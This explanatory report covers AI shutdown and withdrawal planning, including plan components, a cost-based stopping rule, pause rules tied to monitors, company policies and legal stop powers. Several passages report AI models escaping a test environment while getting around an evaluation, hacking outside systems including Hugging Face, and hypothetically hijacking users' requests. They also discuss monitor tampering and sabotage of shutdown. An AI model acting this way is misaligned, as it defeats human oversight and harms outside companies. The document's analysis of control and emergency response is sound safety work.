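# Contingency plans for AI shutdown or withdrawal and their effects on institutional behaviour

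## What a shutdown or withdrawal plan contains

A contingency plan for the shutdown or withdrawal of an AI system sets out who will do what if the system has to stop or its users lose access to it. AI developers write such plans for the models they sell, organisations for the models they depend on, and governments for emergencies that neither could handle alone. Most of these plans will probably go unused, but people who know how they would manage without a system may still buy, build and bargain differently.

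Contingency planning for computer systems is older than modern AI. *Contingency Planning Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Swanson, Wohl and colleagues, 2002), a handbook for US government computing, describes it as interim measures to recover a service after a disruption: moving to another site, using other equipment, or doing the work by hand. Planners for AI borrow all of these measures. But while everyone wants the old service back after a flood in a server room, a model with a dangerous fault may itself be the hazard, so planners also have to allow for never switching it on again.

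*Shutdown* means stopping an AI system from running, either for everyone or within one organisation, as when a hospital shuts down its own installation while other customers keep using theirs. *Withdrawal* means ending or suspending users' access to a system, which may still run elsewhere, such as in the developer's laboratory for study. A recent example is the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which its developer, Anthropic, explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A *pause* is a developer's temporary halt to training, testing or release, and customers using its existing models may not notice it.

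Other sources define these terms differently. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for developers, counts four measures as shutdown: removing a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, decommissioning it (which can include destroying data and hardware), and a moratorium on its return until independent reviewers approve. Cutting the power and decommissioning are shutdowns in the strict sense, while market removal is a withdrawal. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, differ more. There, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" covers disabling a system that organisations already have. Withdrawing a working AI service, in the everyday sense, is therefore closer to a recall in EU law.

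The three kinds of planner control different things. A developer that serves its model over the internet can cut off one user or all of them. It cannot do this with a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, so O'Brien and colleagues leave those models out of their framework. An organisation that uses AI can disconnect itself, but it cannot stop the system elsewhere or keep it if the developer withdraws it. Its planning starts with an inventory. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, advises organisations to find out which critical processes contain an AI model, which supplier each one relies on, and what data and systems connect to it. A government may be able to order a stop, but it also has to consider everyone the order would affect at once, including power companies and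 hospitals. These plans are connected, because the last step in a developer's plan is often the event that sets off a hospital's plan.

### The parts of a plan

NHS Lothian, the public health service for the Edinburgh area, receives about 16,000 new gastroenterology referrals a year from family doctors, and a specialist has to read each letter and decide how urgent it is and what should happen next. According to NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway*, an AI tool called RITA took over part of this work. It read the letter, predicted the urgency and the next step, and entered the decision in the hospital's records without a human if the referral met certain criteria. It sorted between 40% and 50% of urgent suspected-cancer referrals in this way. *Using AI to improve back office efficiency in the NHS* describes a two-year trial of the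 tool that began in January 2020. Suppose a hospital with a similar tool now writes a plan for losing it.

The plan begins with a *trigger*, the event or finding that puts it into effect. The hospital might act on either a notice from the supplier that access will end or an audit showing that the tool has marked more than a set share of urgent cases as routine. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to derive triggers from specific threats. In one of their examples, evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting, and then to a decision to restrict the model to safety-critical customers. Trigger thresholds are hard to set because staff learn to treat alarms as false if they go off too easily. A list of triggers will also miss some dangers, so their framework lets people start the process by hand when no threshold has been crossed.

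Someone must then have the *authority* to act. O'Brien and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to divide that authority, but set out the options. Shutdown can be automated where a human would be too slow. Many people can each have the power to stop the system, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker may pull a cord to halt the work. The plan should also name a deputy. In one of their scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team follows the written plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The hospital could give its on-call consultant the same power over the referral tool and reserve the decision to restart it for the head of the department.

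The *stopping procedure* is the sequence of technical steps for stopping the system. RITA had two components, an unattended sorter and a desktop assistant that helped clinicians write back to family doctors, so a hospital could stop the sorter and keep the assistant. Staff would first remove the sorter's permission to change patient records. They would then list every referral it had handled since the fault began, because stopping the sorter would not undo the appointments it had already booked.

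A shutdown is harder to carry out on a larger scale. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that stopping an AI system in one building could be as simple as pulling a plug, but that shutting off a data centre also stops everything else running there. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in the same article that the software directing an AI agent can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said they had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, so the figure is a rough indication.

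The next part of the plan is the *fallback*, which does the work while the system is unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues mention an earlier version of the model, ordinary software and human operators as options. For the hospital, the obvious fallback is the consultants. According to NHS England, an experienced clinician takes four to five minutes per referral, while the tool takes a few seconds. Consultants at Edinburgh's Western General Hospital sorted 30 to 40 referrals a day, so reading them all by hand would take roughly two hours to three hours twenty minutes of consultant time a day. Losing the tool would add less work than that, since clinicians were already reading the letters it could not handle.

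Returning to manual sorting would do more than take up consultants' hours. NHS England estimates that automation cut the wait between referral and treatment for urgent suspected cancer by one to three days, and patients would lose those days again. Clinicians had also differed markedly in how they sorted similar letters, and that variation would return. Most importantly, the fallback works only if consultants still have the hours free, so a hospital that has filled the saved time with clinics would have to cancel clinics to use it.

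*Communication* covers who is told what, and in what order. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers sort their customers into tiers in advance and contact safety-critical users first, while a public notice and an email may be enough for individual subscribers. The hospital would tell its booking office immediately, then the referring doctors, then any patients whose letters the tool may have misjudged.

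The last part is *restoration*. O'Brien and colleagues ask for extensive testing, ideally with outsiders involved, and an extremely high bar for returning a model that has proved capable of catastrophe. Because a guarantee of minimum service time in a commercial contract puts pressure on the developer to bring a dangerous model back, they also advise writing exceptions into the contract from the start. The hospital could bring back a repaired tool in the same two stages it used to introduce RITA. In 2019 the tool ran alongside the clinicians, so that staff could compare its decisions with theirs. In 2020 it began to act on two low-risk groups of patients, and clinicians reviewed every decision afterwards.

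### The stopping rule

A plan tells people how to stop. Whether they should is a separate calculation, and a simple version of it comes from weather forecasting, where it helps people decide whether a forecast of frost or storm justifies paying for protection. Let *p* be the probability of a harm that stopping would avert, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the stopping cost, meaning everything the decision-maker loses by stopping the system. Stop when

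*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose that the possible loss is $10 billion and that stopping would cost $200 million in lost revenue, broken services and compensation. The threshold for stopping is 200 million divided by 10 billion, or a 2% chance of disaster. If the organisation has built and tested a fallback that carries most of the work, stopping might cost only $20 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%. At an estimated 1% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $100 million, so the organisation should stop if it has the fallback and carry on if it does not.

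In this rule, *L* covers only the harm that stopping would prevent. If a pathogen design is already circulating, or an agent can carry on with another company's model, stopping may prevent only half of the $10 billion loss, in which case the threshold without a fallback doubles to 4%. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. Vermeer told USA Today that people who hold the switch, but are not liable for the damage if they leave it alone, may have no rational reason ever to use it. A developer that expects to bear a tenth of the $10 billion loss compares its $200 million cost of stopping with $1 billion, and will wait until the probability of harm reaches 20%. For society as a whole, the threshold is 2%, or lower if the developer's $200 million includes sales that would move to a competitor.

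A decision to stop may also fail because people do not carry it out. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add this to the forecasting version. If *q* is the probability that someone acts on a warning, the expected cost after a warning is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. The same formula applies to a stop order. With a 5% chance (*p*) of the $10 billion loss (*L*) and a stopping cost (*C*) of $200 million, doing nothing has an expected cost of $500 million. An order that everyone obeys reduces this to $200 million, but one with an even chance of being obeyed reduces it only to $350 million. As long as *q* stays fixed, a lower chance of obedience makes the order less valuable but leaves the threshold at 2%.

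But *q* may not stay fixed. Someone who stops at a probability of 0.2% will find, 499 times out of 500, that the disaster would not have happened even without the stop. If each apparent false alarm makes staff or customers less willing to obey the next order, a cheap fallback has a drawback that the basic rule leaves out.

Nobody can measure *p* for an AI catastrophe nearly as precisely as in these examples. O'Brien and colleagues stress that such risks are highly uncertain and lack direct precedents. The rule is more useful for comparisons. Whatever the probability is, a lower stopping cost justifies acting on weaker evidence.

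### Planning assumptions and pre-crisis effects

The $20 million in the example is itself a guess about the future. A *planning assumption* is something that a plan takes as given, such as the amount of notice or the existence of a substitute. The hospital assumes that consultants can still sort letters quickly after years of leaving many of them to the tool. It may also assume that the supplier will offer the previous version of the model. That assumption would fail in the scenario with the hijacked requests, where the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether those models share the fault. If an organisation expects stopping to cost $20 million and discovers during the emergency that it costs $200 million, it will have stopped at 1% when it should have carried on. Managers who have never tested a fallback may make the opposite mistake, which is at least as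 easy to make, by assuming that stopping is impossible and so never looking at the evidence for doing it.

Assumptions of this kind can produce a *pre-crisis effect*, a change in behaviour that a plan causes before, or without, anyone carrying it out. Suppose the hospital adopts its plan in March and requires every department using the tool to be able to sort referrals by hand for two weeks. In October, the managers decide not to extend the tool to cardiology because that department has too few staff to meet the requirement. The hospital then depends less on AI than it otherwise would, even though nobody has shut down or withdrawn the tool.

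To count as evidence of a pre-crisis effect, a case should meet three conditions: the organisation's conduct changed after it adopted the plan, the plan explains how the change came about (here, through the two-week requirement), and no other cause explains the change equally well. The third condition is usually the hardest to meet. If the hospital's budget also shrank that summer, the budget may account for the decision about cardiology. Minutes in which the managers cite the requirement would help, and a comparison with similar hospitals that had the same cuts but no plan would help more. Even then, cautious managers may be more likely both to write plans and to expand slowly, in which case their caution, rather than the plan, caused the delay.

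A plan can also have the opposite pre-crisis effect. Managers who believe they could drop the tool at any time may extend it to cardiology sooner than they would have without a plan. A drill that the plan orders is much weaker evidence in either direction, since it may show only that the staff followed instructions.

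## How AI developers plan to stop a running model

Until 2023, researchers had published very little about how a developer should stop a model already in use. Most had concentrated on testing models before release. O'Brien and colleagues argued that such testing would miss some dangers. A model may cause trouble only when it interacts with other software or when somebody invents a new kind of misuse. People also keep finding ways to extend what a finished model can do, for example by connecting it to tools that let it act on its own.

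### Restricting a model before removing it

The framework offers a range of responses, of which shutdown is the most extreme. A developer can block particular users, or everyone except customers on an approved list (an *allowlist*). It can cap each user's requests per hour. It can remove or weaken a function, for instance by filtering out text that looks like malicious code, and it can forbid risky uses. It can also combine these measures.

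In one of their invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Under the old limit, programs that run the model as an independent agent had to stop a few minutes into each hour. Now they can run without interruption. Journalists later discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, while other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on its allowlist, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers.

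Developers already use partial restrictions for smaller problems. In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a developer restricting access during an incident. Salesforce's MuleSoft division now sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios).

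A partial restriction costs less than a shutdown but usually prevents less harm. Having this option makes it reasonable to act at a lower risk of disaster, and to wait for a higher risk before shutting down completely. In the earlier example, a shutdown costs $200 million, would prevent a $10 billion loss, and is worthwhile above a 2% chance of disaster. If a cap on requests costs $10 million and would prevent half the loss, it is worth imposing above a 0.2% chance. Once the cap is in place, a full shutdown costs another $190 million and would prevent the other $5 billion loss, so it is worthwhile only above 3.8%.

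This works only if the restriction holds. In another of their cases, outsiders use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a more capable one, which starts giving out dangerous information, including a method for making rabies airborne. Its developer considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but removes the model completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

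A developer also has to prepare for partial restrictions well in advance. To exempt emergency services from a cap, it must know which accounts are theirs, and to forbid a use, it needs some way of finding out what its customers do. A developer that takes the plan seriously would start asking customers more questions when they sign up. That would be a pre-crisis effect, but O'Brien and colleagues only recommend the practice and offer no evidence that anyone adopted it because of a plan.

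### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into four stages, adapted from US government guidance on computer security incidents. During *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns authority, agrees fallbacks with customers and trains its staff. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making one team responsible for the whole process, similar to a security operations centre, which watches a company's computer systems around the clock.

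In the second stage, *monitoring and analysis*, staff sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and harmless activity that the developer approved, such as a security test. Real incidents move on to *execution*, which consists of containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading and can be as simple as disabling one account. Remediation fixes the cause, which may mean retraining the model and then checking that the repair has not created a new fault. Remediation can be worthwhile even when containment fails. If a user has already circulated the design of a pathogen, the developer cannot get it back, but it can still prevent the model from producing another.

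In the last stage, *recovery and follow-up*, the developer decides whether to restore the model. If no adequate repair exists, the developer should retire it. The developer also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem and shares what it learns with other companies whose models may have the same fault.

O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to have strong reasons not to shut down a model. A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor. The developer may also face lawsuits and lose its reputation for reliability, and if it acts alone, a less careful company may overtake it. They thought the pressure to keep models running would grow as more people came to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts,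 after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to rely on it, so these cases are weak evidence of how a company would treat a model that thousands of businesses use every day.

Most of the proposed remedies involve agreeing on terms and procedures in advance. Contracts would give the developer the right to restrict the model and specify the refunds it would owe. The industry would agree on common procedures so that a company does not lose business just for acting first. Another proposal is to penalise developers that do not follow their own plans. This analysis is a forecast of how companies would behave, based partly on other industries.

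### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and software for building them, disclosed that autonomous software had attacked its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report, the attack began when a model escaped from its test environment while trying to get around an evaluation of its cybersecurity skills.

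Whatever plan OpenAI had did not stop the agents before they broke into another company, and the public first heard of the attack from the victim. The incident also differs from the cases in the 2023 framework, which concern models already available to customers. In each of those cases, outsiders help to reveal the problem through journalists' investigations, social media posts about exploits, or customers' ratings of answers as unsatisfactory. A model in internal testing has no customers to report problems, but stopping it should be less disruptive because no hospital or power company depends on it.

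OpenAI then rebuilt its response system. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. If so, the rule would have required a pause more than 23 hours before the breach. But OpenAI already knew how the attack had unfolded when it made this claim. An early alert would also have helped only if the responders had read it correctly and the pause had worked, so a surprise drill would be better evidence.

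OpenAI changed the plan in response to the incident, so the change does not count as a pre-crisis effect of the old plan. The new rule could influence how OpenAI designs its tests, because researchers who know that an unexplained alert will halt their work in half an hour have a reason to set up tests that cause fewer such alerts.

The alternative is a rule that someone must approve a pause. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework contains a version of this rule. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "the response plan will be reviewed and approved" by bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. That may be sensible when an evaluation finds a worrying ability in a model that nobody is using yet, because a council has time to discuss it. It would be a poor way to stop an agent that is breaking into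 another company's systems overnight, when the council may not be able to meet quickly.

OpenAI's rule and an approval rule give the same result whenever the responders are sure. If nobody knows what is going on, or the person in charge does not respond, work stops under OpenAI's rule but continues under an approval rule.

Suppose a developer receives 100 alerts a year, of which 2 are real and 98 are false. Responders clear 90% of the false alarms, about 88, within half an hour. The other 10 lead to needless pauses. If responders never mistake a real incident for a false alarm, both real incidents also trigger pauses under the rule, for a total of 12 a year.

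Suppose the same developer requires approval. One of the two real incidents is obvious, and a manager approves the pause immediately. The other looks as ambiguous as the 10 false alarms that nobody could clear, so the manager waits for better evidence in all 11 cases. This avoids 10 needless pauses but lets one real incident continue. If a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, pausing by default costs an extra $1 million a year. That is worthwhile if stopping the ambiguous incident early prevents more than $1 million of damage, which seems likely for an attack on another company.

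The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If responders could clear only half of the false alarms in time, there would be 49 needless pauses, costing $4.9 million. If there were 1,000 alerts a year and still only 2 were real, clearing 90% of the false alarms would leave about 100 needless pauses. A pause would also cost far more than $100,000 if it interrupted a service that hospitals use, so the rule suits internal agents better than public products.

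The half-hour limit has another weakness. Responders can keep the work going only by declaring a false alarm, and after several needless pauses they may do so too quickly. If they wrongly cleared one real incident in ten, the developer would miss one every five years. The developer could reduce the temptation by asking for a written reason for each clearance and by not blaming staff for pauses that turn out to be unnecessary.

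OpenAI says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". There is a good case for this, because half an hour is a long time for software that can act in seconds. But automation would remove the human check that catches mistakes. If every alert in the example caused an automatic stop, the number of needless stops would rise from 10 to 98.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest easing this trade-off by responding mildly to weak evidence and shutting the model down only when the evidence is strong. In their scenario of the model that hijacks other users' requests at night, the system automatically cuts off all but a small group of essential users once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. The full shutdown comes only after the security team has investigated. OpenAI could similarly let software cut off an agent's internet access immediately and leave the remaining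 decisions to the responders.

In October 2026, three US agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary practices for developers that train and test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies want developers to have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for failures of the controls, including when the monitor breaks down or someone tampers with it. A rule that relies on alerts would miss a broken monitor, because it sends none. After a shutdown, the agents should stay off until the developer has checked that its monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also advise keeping the model's weights and test environment to the extent that an investigation needs them.

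### What developers have published

When a developer publishes its plan for stopping a model, outsiders such as hospitals can base their own plans on it.

The broadest comparison of company policies is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve published policies set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight did so for halting development. Six companies did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development over inadequate safeguards, so the count is partly out of date.

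These figures are weaker evidence of plans to stop a running model than they seem, because METR defines both conditions in terms of a dangerous capability that emerges before the developer has suitable protections ready. Meta, for instance, says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. That commitment covers when to hold back a model, but not how to respond to one that is already causing harm. The nine elements that METR compares do not include removal after release or restoration to service, although individual policies may cover these under other headings.

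Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, examined this gap more directly in August 2026. It assessed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI against six priority practices from its own control standard. According to Assodigitale, these include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending them after a rise in flagged behaviour, having independent parties check the arrangements, and publishing the results. Guidelight also looked for a containment plan. According to Inc. Russia, this is a protocol, prepared in advance, for a model that tries to escape control. It sets out which permissions the company would revoke, who could keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when to take it offline completely.

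OpenAI received the highest score, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta received the lowest. OpenAI led largely because it had suspended work, including some training, after several security incidents and had described what it would require before restarting. Even so, Guidelight could not identify a formal public plan for future incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked the improved score to the details OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack.

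This method favours companies that have already had an emergency and talked about it. A developer that hasn't had one has had fewer chances to show that it would stop a model. But a lack of emergencies does not explain the scores of Anthropic and Meta, since Inc. Russia reports that their systems also gained unintended internet access during safety tests and hacked into outside systems.

Guidelight used only public material, so a low score does not prove that a company lacks an internal plan. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and has used it. Google said the assessment did not reflect all of its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

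Companies may have a legal reason not to publish detailed plans. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company could face claims of false advertising if it made a very specific public promise and failed to keep it. Specific plans are therefore risky to publish, even though they would be useful to customers. California has begun to change this incentive by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

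### Emergency planning in China

Chinese authorities have approached AI emergencies through their existing system for disasters. In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the country's first attempt at a structured playbook. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into the same phases China uses for natural disasters and epidemics: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

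Zhang and colleagues go further, proposing that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain safety policies like those that METR compared. They focus mainly on the first two phases, and compare this to preferring fire-resistant buildings over fire escapes. For the response phase, they propose that developers suspend or restrict both public and internal access to critically dangerous models. Internal access matters because the Hugging Face attack came from models in testing. They also want the companies that supply computing power to cut off a model that is spreading by itself. Afterwards, investigators would look for the causes without punishing the people involved, and staff would rehearse past incidents and near misses.

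The proposal has no equivalent of the 30-minute rule, so it does not specify how long a developer may wait before suspending access. It would, however, turn voluntary policies into a legal duty, which may be necessary. Twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks under the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of them have not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

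### Models that anyone can download

The plans described so far assume that the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. Customers of a hosted model send each request to those computers and have no copy of the model themselves, so the developer can cut off their access by refusing further requests. If another company also holds the weights, the developer needs that company's cooperation, which is why O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to treat such partnerships carefully and to include partners in their response plans.

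A downloaded model works without any further contact with its developer. The developer can delete the original file, publish a warning and ask websites to remove their copies, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. In the invented case of the leaked model, the company whose hosted model was attacked could remove that model within hours, but the leaked model that made the attack possible stayed in circulation. The company could only get a copy of the leaked model and use it to train better defences.

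What a recall of downloaded weights could achieve depends on the danger. If the model has a fault that deletes its users' files, most users will want to replace it, and a clear warning may prevent much of the harm. If the danger is that the model helps people make weapons, the users who matter most are the ones who will keep it. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% of them delete it, the remaining 100 may include everyone who intended to misuse it. The recall would then have deprived 9,900 harmless users of the model without preventing any of the deliberate harm.

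Authorities can still limit where people use such software. Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and in early 2026 central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. Zhang and colleagues present the episode as an early signal of the risks of such agents, and note that the official measures resembled parts of an emergency response. The restriction covered organisations that the regulators could instruct, but it did not recall the software from anyone else.

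Control over hardware might reach further. Large models need powerful chips, and a cloud company can stop serving a customer who runs a dangerous model. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. Axios reports that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge ones. Chips sold without it would still run any model their owners had downloaded. The developer of an open model therefore has its last reliable chance to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights.

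## Who has the authority to order a stop

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a machine requires a switch, someone with the authority to use it, and rules about what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. Perez's example is a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

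Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, so people at the station had the authority to stop it but were unwilling to. With AI, people often lack the authority as well. American courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew. Switching the software off would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

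### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to measure how common this is. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents. He developed his classification rules on 80 of them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements using a preregistered procedure and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

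In 972 of these incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, which are 52% of all the incidents, a stop was possible in principle but not available. In 126 of those, nobody had built the necessary technology. In the remaining 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make its owner use it.

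Of the 241 systems that stopped, only 32 did so because of a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies withdrew 76 themselves, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the other 34.

The balance is different for systems that act over several steps with little supervision. When no stop was available for these systems, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only 5. The numbers are small, and half of the 30 cases involve vehicles, but they suggest that new legal powers would be least effective for these systems, which worry lawmakers most, unless developers must also build a way to stop them.

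The 80% figure has other limitations. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably omits stops that quietly prevented harm. A withdrawal after the harm is complete also counts as no stop. The fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 is one of the 972, although no official could have intervened in time. The two models' classifications matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder or more serious cases where the classifications matched, and changed five of them.

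The count of 506 also depends on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. His reason was that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that works across borders. But he acknowledges that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible either, so another researcher might have put many of these cases in the technical group. The evidence for a legal gap is clearer in cases like COMPAS, which this decision does not affect.

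### Powers in force

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. The two existing powers that matter most for the largest models come from the EU's AI Act and US export controls. The table compares them with a power proposed in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress.

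| | EU AI Act | US export controls | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | A national-security concern | A "covered incident" has occurred |
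| Scope | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model | Access by foreign nationals | Any proportionate step, from suspending one account to full shutdown |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unclear, because the 2026 directive is unpublished | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order |
| Appeal | The EU's Court of Justice can review a fine | Courts can review an order only after it takes effect | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |

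The Commission's power covers the model itself, while national authorities deal with the AI systems that companies build from such models. These authorities can act even against a system that complies with the law if it still presents a risk. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can give its operator up to fifteen working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. Fifteen working days may be quick enough for a biased recruitment tool, but far too slow for an agent that is breaking into computers.

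The Act also provides for a stop button on high-risk systems, and requires organisations to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. Once these delayed duties apply, they will fall on private companies and their staff, and no public official will be able to press the button or order anyone else to. Organisations will also have to judge the danger themselves, largely from the supplier's instructions.

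Export controls work quickly but were designed for a different purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that could might have obeyed the same directive and continued serving Americans, even if the model were dangerous in anyone's hands. The government has not stated the directive's legal basis, so other developers cannot tell what evidence would lead to another one.

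South Korea's law has a clearer trigger, which is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. To prevent such harm, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, supplier or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the law puts no particular agency in charge, and Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the responsible agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident without waiting for the developer to act. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

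### The proposed American powers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and to do so when ordered. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the developer would still operate the switch, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers.

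The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes its weights for download would probably fall outside the bill. A new model might also fall outside it if officials count revenue separately for each model, because the model would have no revenue from the previous year. The department could close these gaps when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards.

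An incident triggers the emergency power if an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage also counts. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. The incident need not involve deaths, since an attempt to evade a monitor is enough.

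After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The larger fine would ruin a developer that only just meets the revenue test, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from its model. A developer that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy the order, pay the fine and keep 85% of the revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American fine at its highest rate. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to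 ignore.

The sponsors' text of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it by OpenAI's agents, though Anadolu presents the bill as a reaction to that attack. The bill might not have covered the attack, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The attack began during an internal evaluation, which is structured testing in the ordinary sense.

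The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. That reading is reasonable, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so that term has no such limit. Some exclusion is necessary, because researchers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and should not face a shutdown order each time they succeed. The exclusion could end when a test affects people or computers outside it.

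According to Roll Call, the agents ran on a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. An unreleased model has no outside customers or revenue, so it would fail two of the coverage tests if officials assessed it separately.

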